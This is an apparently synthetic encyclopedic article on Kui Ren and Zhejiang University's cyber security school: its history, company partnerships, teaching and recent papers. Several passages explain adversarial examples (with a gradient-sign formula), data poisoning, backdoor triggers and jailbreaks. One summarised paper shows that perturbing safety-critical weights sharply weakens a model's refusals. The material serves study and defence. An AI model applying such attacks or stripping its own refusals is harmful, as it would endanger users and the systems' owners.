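# Kui Ren and AI Security Research and Teaching at Zhejiang University

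## Kui Ren and the founding of the School, 2017 to 2019

Kui Ren (任奎) is a computer security researcher at Zhejiang University, a public university in Hangzhou, eastern China. In 2019 he became dean of its new School of Cyber Science and Technology (the School), which does research and trains students in protecting data, software, networks and AI systems. By then he had spent most of his career in the United States, working on data security and privacy. The School has since built laboratories with Chinese technology companies, and in September 2025 it and Huawei released a safety-trained version of the language model DeepSeek-R1. That release extended the School's work somewhat into AI safety, a field related to computer security but with partly different aims.

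### Career before Hangzhou

Ren earned a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and a master's in materials science at Zhejiang University, then a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts (Welch, 2016, *Ren named IEEE fellow*). He then moved to the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists among his former affiliations (*Kui Ren 0001*). In 2012 he joined the State University of New York at Buffalo, where he directed a security and privacy laboratory.

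He worked there on cloud and outsourcing security, wireless and wearable systems, and human-centred computing. Cloud security deals with the problem that a company keeping its records on someone else's servers has to trust the owner not to read, lose or alter them, unless cryptography makes that trust unnecessary. The US National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Amazon's cloud business all funded parts of this work. IEEE, the international engineering association, made Ren a fellow at 37 "for contributions to security and privacy in cloud computing and wireless networks". Neither that citation nor Welch's account of the research mentions AI.

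Ren's biographies do not say when he returned to China, but dated pages place the move between January 2016, when he was still an associate professor at Buffalo, and May 2018. By 24 May 2018, when he opened a joint laboratory with the e-commerce company Alibaba in Hangzhou, he was director of Zhejiang University's Cyberspace Security Research Center, according to the university's *Alibaba joins ZJU in establishing cyberspace security laboratory* (2018). The university also described him there as a member of the state's recruitment programme for global experts, so the national government probably played a part in the move. He most likely arrived in 2017, the year the centre was founded, but this is undocumented and assumes that he ran the centre from the beginning.

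Ren's appointments at Buffalo and Zhejiang may have overlapped for a time. The University at Buffalo library page *Kui Ren* describes him in the present tense as SUNY Empire Innovation Professor, a named chair, and records a Chancellor's Award in 2018, but the page may be out of date.

AI security entered his published list of interests at about the time of the move. It was last of five topics at the Alibaba laboratory in 2018, but a year later it was first, ahead of data security, in a notice for a guest lecture, Zhejiang University of Technology's *5月30日浙江大学任奎学术报告预告* (2019). The order of such a list is weak evidence, and the lecture covered other topics, namely recognising people by a radar reading of their heartbeat and tracing 3D-printed objects by the small flaws each printer leaves. The same notice credits Ren with more than 250 papers and 25,000 citations. He cannot have built that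 record in the year or two since leaving Buffalo, so the reputation he brought to the School rested mainly on his earlier work.

### AI security, AI safety and *anquan*

AI security means protecting AI models, their data and the systems that run them from adversaries who try to attack, steal or misuse them. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. For example, a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose has a safety problem even if nobody has tampered with it. The two overlap when someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to hurt a neighbour, because the chatbot has been attacked and its answer could cause harm.

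The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so Chinese writers mostly don't have to choose between the two as English writers do. The School's Chinese name, 网络空间安全学院, means "school of cyberspace *anquan*". Its official English name leaves the word out, which avoids the choice.

In a project that Ren leads, the word *anquan* covers several kinds of work. In *喜讯!区块链研究院获批立项杭州市重点科研计划项目* (2024), the Hangzhou High-Tech Zone (Binjiang) Institute of Blockchain and Data Security, which the university's State Key Laboratory and the local government set up together, announced that the city had approved research into testing the *anquan* of large models. The research covers the data behind a model, the software framework it runs on, the content it generates, and whether AI-generated material complies with the rules. Protecting data is security in the English sense, while judging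 whether an answer does harm is closer to safety. Compliance depends on what Chinese regulators forbid, which may not match either.

The School's researchers cover the same range. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学网络空间安全学院团队情况介绍表*, a profile of them from about 2024, describes Qin Zhan's work on adversarial attacks, poisoned data and backdoors, which are all plainly security topics. It also describes Chu Zhixuan's work on 安全可信人工智能, which translates equally well as "secure and trustworthy AI" or "safe and trustworthy AI", and on ethics and value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

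Always translating *anquan* the same way can therefore mislead readers about "AI safety in China". Using "safety" throughout groups a laboratory that protects training data from theft with one that studies whether models deceive their users, and using "security" throughout hides Chu's work on alignment. Official translations help only a little. Zhejiang University calls its testing platform AIcert an "AI Security" platform on the School's English site, while *S-Eval*, a 2025 paper Ren co-authored, offers a "safety evaluation" of language models. What a project tested, and against which harm, is a more reliable guide than the label.

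### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. For instance, a few stickers on a stop sign might cause a car's camera system to classify it as a speed limit sign while a human driver still recognizes it easily. The attacker does this without changing the model, by exploiting its learned reliance on visual patterns that people ignore.

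Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, if fraudsters could add their own messages, labeled as ordinary mail, to a spam filter's training data, the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an office door with face recognition might work faultlessly for years but also open for any stranger wearing one particular pair of spectacles. Poisoning the training data is a common way to plant a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to find because the owner can test the door on every employee and see nothing wrong.

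Model theft, also called model extraction, is copying a model without permission, either by taking its files or by reconstructing it from its answers. A firm might subscribe to a rival's translation service, collect many translations and train a cheap imitation on them, taking the expensive part of the rival's work without breaking into anything.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a familiar mild form, a user asks a chatbot again after a refusal and claims to be writing a novel. This requires no access to the model's inner workings.

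Ren has co-authored recent papers on each of these. For 2025 alone, dblp lists *MagShadow* on adversarial examples, *PoiSAFL* on poisoning, *REFINE* on defence against backdoors, *FDINet* on model extraction and *MAJIC* on jailbreaks. He is listed last or next to last on all five, the usual place for a senior researcher or head of a group. The titles are good evidence of what the people around Ren work on, but much weaker evidence of what he did himself.

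### From a specialisation to a school

Zhejiang University was teaching information security well before Ren came back. The order of events here comes from the fullest version of a staff profile that the university has reissued over the years, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表* (about 2025). The university set up an information security specialisation in 2012. In 2016 it became one of the first in the country with the right to award master's degrees and doctorates in cyberspace security as a separate discipline. Chinese universities need approval for such degrees in each discipline, and without it a separate school would have had little to offer graduate students.

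Neither step depended on Ren. He joined Buffalo in 2012 and was still there at the start of 2016, and the university does not credit him with any part in the application.

The research centre followed in 2017, to pool the strengths of several of the university's top-rated disciplines. The School opened in 2019 with Ren as dean, and that year the university selected cyberspace security as one of seven disciplines for development. The Ministry of Education recognised the undergraduate degree in information security as a national first-class programme in 2020.

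The university's president, Wu Zhaohui, personally chaired the leading group for the build-up, according to Zhejiang University's edition of about 2022. Chinese administrators usually use a leading group to push a priority through several departments at once, and few new schools have theirs chaired by the president. There is no record of how Wu and Ren, the dean, divided the decisions, so credit for the speed of the founding belongs to both, and to the university that made the subject a priority. The state also had an interest in the School, which describes its research as guided by the country's major strategic needs in cyberspace security.

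That 2022 edition also sets out four research fields:

- data security and privacy, which includes ways of computing on information without exposing it;
- software and hardware security, from operating systems down to chips;
- AI security;
- network and communications security.

The list is the same in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions. It is less certain that the School had settled on it by 2019, though AI security was on Ren's agenda by then. By about 2022 the School had also taken on what it describes as the science ministry's first major research project on AI security. So AI security was part of the School's plan before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made language models a public concern.

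### Ren's offices since 2019

Biographies of Ren from different years list different titles, which readers can mistake for promotions or resignations. Much of the confusion comes from the similar names of two institutions, the School and the university's College of Computer Science and Technology (the College). Many of the School's staff also belong to the College.

In May 2019 Ren was director of the research centre and executive dean of a computer innovation institute. Around 2022 the university listed him as dean of the School and director of a provincial laboratory for blockchain and cyberspace governance. Zhejiang University's biography from early 2023 lists him as dean of the School and deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, a national laboratory at the university. A conference biography from the same year, IEEE ICCC's *security and privacy in intelligent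 voice systems*, instead lists him as associate dean of the College and director of an "Institute of Cyber Science and Technology". Both biographies give the same citation figures, an h-index of 89 (89 papers with at least 89 citations each) and more than 44,000 citations, so they were probably written within months of each other. The simplest reading is that Ren was dean of the School and associate dean of the College at the same time.

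By 2024 he had become dean of the College. *Kui Ren*, his speaker page for the Black Hat security conference, lists him as dean and as executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, and the laboratory's news from August 2024 gives the same two titles. The School's staff profile from about 2024 names Ren as head of the School's team and dean of the College. It lists two vice-deans of the School, Qin Zhan and Wang Zhibo, but no dean.

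The evidence leans against Ren having handed the School to someone else. Zhejiang University's *School of Cyber Science and Technology*, an undated page that was online in December 2025, lists Ren as dean and Shen Xuemin as chief scientist. The page could be years out of date, so it is limited evidence. But people with several posts often give only the largest in a short biography, and none of these documents names another dean.

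The latest evidence of Ren as dean of the School is the page from December 2025, and there is no sign of a successor. The only source for 2026 is dblp, a bibliography that gives the School as his affiliation and lists a journal article of his from that year on private messaging, but does not record deanships.

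## Work with Ant Group, Alibaba and Huawei, from 2019

### The Ant laboratory and its white paper

Ant Group, which grew out of Alibaba, runs Alipay, one of China's two dominant mobile payment services. In 2019, the year the School opened, Ant and Zhejiang University founded a Fintech Center. The center's first laboratory worked on data security and privacy protection, and according to Zhejiang University (2020), Ren directed it with Tao Wei, a vice-president of Ant. The subject matters to Ant because a payment service uses models to check within seconds whether a face or a purchase is genuine, and anyone who can fool those models can take money.

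In December 2020 the laboratory published its *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2020)*, which surveys recent research and proposes a security solution for AI applications. It covers the "endogenous" security of AI, meaning the weaknesses of AI itself rather than the use of AI to catch intruders in other systems. The white paper took nearly a year to produce and runs to almost 60,000 words, by which the university almost certainly means Chinese characters.

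The white paper sorts threats into attacks on models, attacks on data and attacks on "carrying systems", presumably the software and hardware that run a model. It compares the strengths and weaknesses of recent research by application and by what each study assumes about the attacker. The university's announcement doesn't describe the parts of the proposed solution. It also credits the laboratory as a whole, so Ren's own contribution is unclear.

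The Ant laboratory was early to the subject, but other Chinese institutions were writing about the same problems. In the same month, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020) set out an AI security framework to help companies build up their defences in stages. A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, led the drafting under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360 took part, but Ant and Alibaba are not among the drafting organisations.

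### A payment app's face check

When a payment app checks a customer's face before releasing money, the risk is that it accepts a thief's face as the customer's. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which other researchers computed a pattern for spectacle frames and 3D-printed them. A face recognition network then identified the wearers as the people they were trying to impersonate.

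To find such a pattern, an attacker works out how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the error. In the simplest version of the method, the altered image x′ is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the original image, y its correct label, L the model's error and ε the size of the step. For the spectacles, the attacker changes only the pixels that the frames cover, and aims for one particular wrong answer.

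Computing this directly requires a copy of the model, which a thief would not normally have. But the thief could train a stand-in on the app's answers, as in model theft. Attacks that work on the stand-in often work on the original too. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, patterns computed on one network misled other networks more than 53% of the time. Locking the account after a few failures makes it much harder for the thief to collect enough answers.

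The threat to data is that the face check reveals something about the people whose photographs were used to train it. Two months after the white paper, *Survey of artificial intelligence data security and privacy protection* (Ren, Meng and colleagues, 2021) divided such leaks by where they occur. Some come from the model's answers, which an attacker might use to reconstruct a customer's face, find out whether a person's photographs were in the training data, or copy the model. Others occur when many phones train a shared model. Each phone keeps its photographs and sends only its corrections to the model, but an eavesdropper can sometimes recover private data from the corrections.

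The survey groups the defences into those that change the model's structure, those that obscure the information it gives out and those that control queries. To obscure information, for example, an app could answer only "match" or "no match" instead of giving a score to four decimal places. Poisoned photographs probably also belong under data, since the attacker gets in through the data, although the damage appears in the model.

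The carrying system is everything else that has to work, including the phone's operating system. A flaw there might let malware change the model's output from "no match" to "match". The thief would then get the money even though the original output was correct, and a company that tested only its model would miss the problem. Including the carrying system is the most useful feature of the three-part scheme, because researchers who specialise in models can easily forget the rest.

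All of these cases involve an attacker. The 2020 scheme has no obvious place for a safety failure such as the app locking a customer out of her own savings after facial surgery, or for a chatbot's harmful answers. Ren's later work partly addresses harmful answers. He leads a large-model testing project for the city of Hangzhou, with trials planned in finance, that also examines generated content. According to Zhejiang University, the institute running the project had already released AIcert, a platform that checks data quality, algorithms, models and software frameworks. Those checks closely follow the 2020 scheme.

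### How much a proof can cover

The university and Ant said they hoped to build a foundation for China's AI strategy through "provably safe" AI. The Chinese phrase was probably 可证明安全, which cryptographers translate as "provable security", so the English wording may be a stronger claim than they intended. In cryptography, such a proof typically shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable.

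Proofs were appealing in 2020 because many defences that lacked them had failed. Ren and colleagues divide defences into heuristic and certified ones. A heuristic defence performs well against particular attacks but offers no guarantee against others. The most successful is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Many other heuristic defences failed once an attacker knew the model and adapted to the defence. Attacks of this kind broke seven of nine defences presented at one major conference in 2018.

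A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. For an image x that the model correctly labels y, the guarantee has the form

f(x′) = y for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where f is the model and ε is now the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel. Nobody can test every x′, since there are far too many. One method instead considers the set of all outputs that the model could produce from the permitted images. That set has a very complicated shape, so the researcher draws a simpler, larger one around it. If even the larger shape contains no wrong answer, no attack within the limit can succeed. If it does contain one, the model may still be secure, but the proof fails.

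Repeating this for a set of test images gives a minimum for the model's accuracy under any permitted attack. If the proof succeeds for 60 out of 100 photographs, the model will still get at least 60 right. Ren and colleagues judged that certified defences still performed much worse in practice than adversarial training.

Even a strong certificate would cover only part of the face check. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the certificate does not apply to the printed spectacles, because they change some pixels by far more than 8, even though they change relatively few. For a new customer, the method can prove that small alterations will not change the model's answer, but not that the original answer was right. No certificate of this kind covers stolen training data or malware on the phone. Chatbots are even harder to certify, because nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of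 a harmful answer.

Proofs work better under the other two headings. Zhao Yongwang, a professor at the School, works on formal verification, which proves that a program follows a written specification for every possible input. According to Zhejiang University's staff profile of about 2023, the School's researchers verified several Chinese operating systems and critical aerospace systems, and China's crewed space programme uses the results. For data, Zhang Bingsheng works on cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their records. Qin Zhan works on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a published result can depend only slightly on any one person's data.

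These methods largely predate the white paper. Even on a perfectly verified operating system, a face check would still admit the thief in the printed spectacles. For models, the School's main public product since then has been AIcert. The notice of the Hangzhou project lists "theoretical verification" among its strengths, but most of what it describes is testing, which can find weaknesses but cannot prove that there are none. So the School has probably moved closer to provable security for data and systems, but much less so for models.

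### Laboratories, contracts and products

The Ant laboratory was one of several links with companies. A joint laboratory is a standing partnership, while a contract pays for a particular piece of research. Neither means that a company has put the results into a product. The table shows what the university reports for the four companies that have funded Ren.

| Company | Joint laboratory | Research funding | Products that use the School's work, according to the university |
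|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Data security and privacy protection, 2019 | Projects led by Ren, Qin and Zhao | Financial systems, not named |
| Alibaba | Cyberspace security, 2018 | Projects led by Ren and Qin | Datatrust |
| Huawei | System and data security, by about 2023 | Projects led by Ren, Qin and Zhao | HarmonyOS and a network security testing platform |
| Amazon | None listed | Projects led by Ren | None named |

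Amazon's funding probably dates mostly from Ren's years at Buffalo, where its cloud business supported his research. The Chinese companies have much broader links with the School. Zhejiang University's profile of about 2024 also lists a laboratory with Zheshu, a digital media group in the province. A year later the School had more than ten joint platforms, including some with China Unicom, People's Daily Online and the state institute that led the rival framework of 2020. Huawei later worked with the School on DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

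Zhao's contracts are the easiest to understand because the university names their subjects. For Huawei, he verified the security policies of its cloud service and the private networks that customers rent on it. For Ant, he worked on a security framework for its distributed financial systems. These contracts concern infrastructure and may not involve AI.

Qin has the closest reported connection between company money and AI security. Zhejiang University's profile of about 2025 credits him with more than ten company projects in five years, from Huawei, Alibaba, Ant, Zheshu and others. It lists three information systems that use his results:

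- Datatrust, Alibaba's shared platform for data security;
- a platform that Huawei uses to test the security of data networks;
- the AI security testing platform of City Brain, the system through which Hangzhou manages traffic and other city services.

The same profile names China Southern Power Grid, on whose expert committee Ren sits, and the train maker CRRC Zhuzhou as users. It also says the work protects the privacy and data of on the order of a hundred million users. That figure probably counts everyone who uses the products, however small Qin's contribution to each. The profile also advertises to prospective students, and it does not identify which algorithm went into which product. It is decent evidence that companies use the work, but it does little to show how much protection the work gives.

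City Brain serves a city government. Two of Qin's colleagues, Wang Zhibo and Lin Feng, also report that it uses their research. A method that companies helped pay for can therefore end up in public administration, where residents cannot simply choose another supplier.

### Who chooses the questions

The School gains a good deal from these partnerships. Payment companies deal every day with real fraud, which university laboratories mostly have to simulate. Deployment is also a harder test than publication, because a defence that takes ten seconds to run might do well in a paper but be useless at a checkout. People also move between the School and the companies. Chu Zhixuan, for example, previously trained large models at Alibaba and Ant. Graduates can find jobs at companies that already know their supervisors.

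The worry is that companies pay for answers to their own questions. A list of research topics from Ant Group (2021), which appeared on the China Computer Federation's website, gives some idea of what Ant wanted to know. One of its 18 AI topics combines AI attack and defence with trustworthy AI. Others include bias in the data behind risk decisions, customer-service dialogue, copyright infringement in videos and the psychology of users making financial decisions. Most of the topics are recognisably the problems of a payment company. Ant presumably meant the list for academics in general. Ant and the federation also run a joint research fund, from which Yang Kun of the School has held a grant.

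AI security was already among Ren's interests in 2018, so Ant did not draw him into the subject. The School also receives state money, which makes it less dependent on companies, although ministries have priorities too. By about 2025, its researchers had led more than 80 national and provincial projects or parts of them.

There is also some evidence that company funding does not stop researchers from finding fault with a funder. Luo Meng, who has worked on projects with Huawei and Ant, reported security flaws in mobile browsers to Alibaba and Google, and both companies confirmed them and paid rewards. Some of this work may date from before Luo joined the School in 2022. But companies generally welcome private reports of bugs that they can fix. They have much less reason to fund a study of whether a payment app should collect facial data at all, or of how many honest customers its fraud checks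 reject. If funders do influence the School's research, they are more likely to cause a shortage of such studies than false results in published ones.

The public documents do not show how much control the companies have. Neither the 2020 announcement nor the university's staff profiles give the value or length of any company contract, who owns the results, or whether a company may review, delay or block a paper. Ren and his colleagues publish a great deal, so a general ban on publication is very unlikely. A right to delay or block individual papers is still possible, and it would matter most for papers about serious flaws in a partner's products.

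## Faculty, research and the training of students, 2022 to 2026

### More staff, and more of them on AI

The School's staff grew slowly in these years, and their interests moved towards AI. Zhejiang University's staff profile from about early 2023 lists 29 members. The 2024 edition lists 32 and the 2025 edition 35, and everyone on the first list also appears on the later ones. The full staff is larger. The 2023 profile counts 44 posts, excluding postdoctoral researchers, and eight of those posts are at a research institute in nearby Jiaxing.

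The number of members who list "AI security", in those exact words, as a field doubled from four to eight, counting Ren. Two of the four additions, Zheng Tianhang and Ni Wangze, were new arrivals. The other two were already at the School and changed their descriptions. Lin Feng replaced "AI applications" with "AI security", and Liu Zhenguang, who had listed computer vision, blockchain and AI, now lists AI security and blockchain security. Liu now works on detecting AI-generated images, so his new description may reflect new work, but members can also change their descriptions without changing their research.

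Counting only the exact phrase also leaves out some people. By 2025 Ba Zhongjie listed the security of AI-generated content, Xu Haitao the privacy and security of large language models, Shen Haoting the security of the hardware that runs them, and Luo Meng the security of AI-written code. In early 2023 Ba had listed deepfakes, and the other three had listed nothing specifically about AI. The count of eight therefore probably understates the move towards large models.

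According to Zhejiang University's 2025 profile, the School's staff are 37 years old on average, and more than 80% of them, like Ren, earned their doctorates abroad. Qin Zhan and Ba earned theirs at Buffalo, in 2017 and 2019 respectively, so Ren's years there probably helped with recruitment.

### What the State Key Laboratory adds

Many of the same people also work under the name of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security. A state key laboratory is a research unit that the central government designates and supports, often inside a university. Ren is its executive deputy director, a title that usually means running a laboratory day to day under a director.

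The laboratory adds national standing and probably money, although the staff profiles don't include a budget. It also connects the School's academic research with testing, through the Hangzhou institute that tests large models for the city. Members of the laboratory wrote two of the three AI papers described below, although its name doesn't mention AI. In one paper, Ren, Qin and Zheng list both the laboratory and the Hangzhou institute as their employers. The overlap makes it hard to say what the laboratory achieves that the School would not have achieved anyway.

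### Degrees, courses and company projects

The School trains students from bachelor's to doctoral level. Zhejiang University's 2024 profile lists 110 doctoral and 139 master's students at the School's site, about six for each of its roughly 40 teachers. The 2023 and 2025 editions give no student numbers, so it is unclear whether the student body grew along with the staff.

Yang Ziqi, one of the eight, lists a course on AI security in autumn 2020, a year after the School opened. Every spring from 2022 to 2025 he taught both "Artificial Intelligence Security" and "AI Ethics and Security". The second title suggests that students also study some questions of AI safety, but Yang lists only titles and terms, and neither course has a public syllabus.

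Ji Xiaoyu teaches a course on the security of connected devices in Electrical Engineering, outside Ren's School. Zhejiang University's public slides for his 2026 lecture on AI security are the nearest thing to a syllabus. He first explains how a classifier learns, then covers three groups of attacks: poisoning, adversarial examples and "reverse engineering", which includes both copying a model and recovering its training data. For each group, students learn when the attack happens, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attack damages the model's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

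Ji's example of a backdoor is a program that reads handwritten digits. The attacker adds a small dot to some of the sixes in the training data and labels them as ones. The trained program reads an ordinary six correctly but reads a dotted six as a one. Later slides cover language models and robots, including a robot that falls over when sound waves disturb its motion sensor. Nearly all of these cases involve an attacker, so the lecture teaches AI security much more than AI safety. The lecture is good evidence of what one Zhejiang lecturer considers basic, but Ren's students may learn something different.

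Company projects are also part of the training, and Zhejiang University lists "industry-education integration" among the School's objectives. Doctoral students presumably do much of the work on their supervisors' company projects, but the university does not report how many take part or whether the projects count towards a degree.

There is little information about where graduates go. According to Xu's entry in the 2025 profile, students from his group have gone to university posts, government ministries, technology companies and large financial institutions. The entry gives no numbers, and the other supervisors' entries don't mention destinations.

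### Learning by attacking

Du Wenliang, who joined in 2025 from Syracuse University, has probably influenced security teaching more than anyone else at the School. In 2002 he founded SEED, an open-source collection that has grown to about 40 practical exercises. According to Zhejiang University, 1,100 institutions in more than 80 countries use them, and 290 universities use his textbook.

In a typical SEED exercise, students receive a virtual machine containing a deliberately flawed program. The program might reserve memory for 100 characters but never check how many the user types. The students write a longer input that spills into neighbouring memory and changes what the program does next. Then they switch on the protections found in modern operating systems and see which ones stop the attack. This teaches them why a protection exists and how it can fail, which is hard to learn from a lecture.

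Du built SEED in the United States, so the credit for it belongs to him, Syracuse and the US National Science Foundation, which funded much of his research. The School gained a teacher with more than twenty years' experience designing such exercises. Most of them concern software, networks, the web and cryptography. The method would suit AI security equally well, since students could plant Ji's dotted-six backdoor in a small model, then swap models and look for each other's triggers. It is too early to tell whether Du's arrival has changed the School's AI courses.

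### What competitions test

The School's best-known student success is in the "capture the flag" contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the final, every team runs copies of the same flawed programs. A team scores by breaking into its rivals' copies and stealing secret strings of text, called flags, while repairing its own copies and keeping them working. The contest tests whether people can take apart unfamiliar software, find its flaws and fix them under severe time pressure.

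Zhejiang University lists DEF CON titles in 2020 and 2021. The School's team, AAA, won in 2020 as part of a joint team called A\*0\*E. Both wins came within two years of the School's opening, so they owe much to talent and a hacking club the university already had.

The contest has little to do with AI security in particular. A student could do very well in it without knowing how to train a model or how to tell whether a defence works only against older attacks. The NeurIPS international AI security contest that the 2025 profile says the School's students won is more relevant. NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences. The profile doesn't name the contest or give its year, so it is unclear what the students had to do. Some NeurIPS contests have asked entrants to find backdoors in trained models, and others to attack or defend image classifiers. Organisers normally rank entries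 by their scores on hidden test cases, which rewards methods that work under fixed rules, even though a real attacker can ignore those rules.

Other contests are closer to work on real products. Yang Kun's team entered car security competitions and earned 12 vulnerability numbers, the official identifiers for reported flaws, from the industry ministry. Prizes in general reflect the ability of a school's best students more than that of its average ones.

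### Keeping a model's refusals

Recent papers give a better idea of what students and staff can do in AI security. Three papers on defense from March and April 2026 cover language models, speech and images.

Companies often train open-weight language models further for their own purposes. A hospital that trains one on medical questions, for example, might unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the weights that a model's refusals depend on, so that further training could avoid changing them. Ren is the last of the seven authors.

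They first define S(θ) as the average probability, according to a second "judge" model, that the model's answers to harmful requests are safe. Here θ stands for all the model's weights. They then give each weight θᵢ a score:

ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

The derivative measures how much safety would change if the weight moved slightly, and σ, a standard deviation, estimates how far training is likely to move it. A weight scores highly if training will probably shift it and the shift would affect safety. A model picks whole words, and that choice has no derivative, so the researchers give the judge a weighted blend of the possible words instead.

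To check whether the score finds weights that matter for refusals, they added random noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights in a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The share of harmful requests the model answered on HarmBench, a public test set, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. The same noise raised it only to 15.6% when added to a random 1% of weights, and to 37.6% when added to weights chosen by the best of four older scoring methods.

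For the hospital's problem, they froze the high-scoring weights and trained only the lowest-scoring 10%. After training on medical questions, Llama answered 16.1% of the HarmBench requests, up from 15.0%. When they trained a random 10% instead, it answered 24.1%. Its medical score rose from 80.5 to roughly 84 either way. The loss of safety could slightly exceed the 1% limit stated in the abstract. Over three models and three tasks, it was up to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and up to 2.0 on WildJailbreak, a test set with disguised requests.

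The researchers also used this score to make an unsafe model safer. They trained only the top 1% of weights by score, for 100 steps, on examples of safe answers. A Llama model without safety training then answered 19.1% of WildJailbreak requests, down from 62.5%. The best alternative method reduced the rate to 37.4%.

The method requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also relies on the cooperation of whoever does the training, because anyone who wants to remove the refusals can unfreeze the weights. It is therefore more useful against accidents than against attackers. The medical experiment is one of the clearer cases of AI safety work in the group's output.

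### Hearing a hidden trigger

Speech models can also carry backdoors, so a bank's voice login might accept anyone whose recording includes a certain faint tone. In *STEP* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues try to detect recordings that contain such a trigger when the bank has bought the model from someone else and can see only its final outputs. Ren is the last of the paper's nine authors.

Their method, STEP, uses two tests to distinguish a trigger from a voice. The first mixes the recording with another person's speech. This usually changes the model's answer if the recording is clean, but a strong trigger still determines the answer. The second makes small changes, such as adding a little noise or an echo. These usually don't change the answer for a clean recording, but they may stop a delicate trigger from working. STEP needs no examples of attacks. It runs 15 mixtures and 11 small changes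 on each recording, and flags the recording if the pattern of answers differs too much from that of known clean recordings.

The researchers tested STEP on seven kinds of backdoor in a model that recognises 251 speakers. On average, STEP gave a recording containing a trigger a higher suspicion score than a clean one 97.9% of the time. The best of four existing methods reached 90.4% and, unlike STEP, required the model's confidence in each answer. Two of the others did no better than guessing, and the fourth did worse. STEP's average fell to about 92% when the researchers changed both the type of model and the task.

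These are good results, but a bank would still have some trouble using STEP. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, STEP wrongly flags 4.5% of honest recordings. For 10,000 honest logins a day, that is about 450 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The researchers also poisoned 20% of the training data, much more than the "small fraction" they warn about. A backdoor planted with less data might behave differently.

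### Spotting images from unfamiliar generators

Detectors of AI-generated images tend to do well on images from the generators they were trained on and badly on images from new ones. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because detectors rely on a picture's content when the faint traces of forgery are unfamiliar. Many detectors start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which therefore captures a lot about what pictures contain. But content, such as whose face is in the picture, doesn't indicate whether the picture is real. Ren is again the last of nine authors.

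Their remedy is to remove some of the content. A model represents an image as a long list of numbers, f, and the researchers subtract part of it:

f′ = f − λUUᵀf

U contains the main directions in which f varies with content, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. In a simple trial with fake faces from two unfamiliar collections, the removal raised the detector's score from 66.4 to at most 67.8 on one and from 65.7 to at most 67.0 on the other. The small gains suggest that content explains only part of the problem.

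The full method, which works out the content directions from an unmodified copy of CLIP and adjusts λ for each image, does much better. Shuai and colleagues report that accuracy on synthetic images rose from 93.6% to 96.3% across four benchmarks with 38 datasets in total, which removes about two fifths of the errors. For videos of forged faces, the figure equivalent to STEP's 97.9% rose from 93.4% to 96.3%. Detectors like this could help against frauds such as one in Ji's lecture, in which a company representative in Fuzhou lost 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes in 2023. But fraudsters can switch to a newer generator, so a detector that scores well on current datasets may do worse on later fakes.

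Zheng, Lu Li and Liu, all members of the School's staff, are the three papers' corresponding authors, a role that usually means supervising the work. Ren is again listed last, as the head of a group. For 2025, dblp lists 71 journal and conference papers under his name, many of them on cryptography, privacy or blockchains. Nobody could lead the detailed work on that many, so most of the technical credit for these three papers should go to his colleagues and their students.

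### What the rankings count

The School's objectives also include "ranking among the world's top cybersecurity programs", and its staff profiles report the following places.

| Year | CSRankings, worldwide | ShanghaiRanking, cyberspace security in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint seventh, security only | Third |
| 2023 | First, security and mobile computing, over three years | Not given |
| 2024 | Second, security and mobile computing, over three years | Fourth |

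CSRankings ranks computer science departments by how many papers their staff publish at selected conferences, dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors. The university added mobile computing to the comparison, which makes the rise from seventh to first misleading. Several of the School's staff publish a lot in that field, so the addition may explain much of the rise. The drop to second also means little, because successive three-year windows share most of their papers.

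ShanghaiRanking's subject tables compare Chinese universities on a wider set of measures, including research projects, prizes and senior staff as well as papers. A fall from third to fourth could easily be due to another university's improvement. In 2021 the same organisation ranked Zhejiang's undergraduate degree in information security first in China. That ranking is closer to a judgement on teaching, but it covers the whole degree.

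Paper counts are a particularly poor measure of how well a school teaches AI security. The CSRankings figures cover all of security and mobile computing, so a paper on phone sensors counts as much as one on backdoors, while an AI security paper at a machine learning conference counts under machine learning instead. Staff can also publish many papers with a few excellent doctoral students while teaching everyone else badly. A master's student who learns to test a bank's voice login properly and then goes to work for the bank may never write a paper. Syllabuses, examination tasks and the later work of ordinary graduates would be much better evidence, but the School has published very little of any of these.

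## DeepSeek-R1-Safe and the School's place in Chinese AI safety, 2025 to 2026

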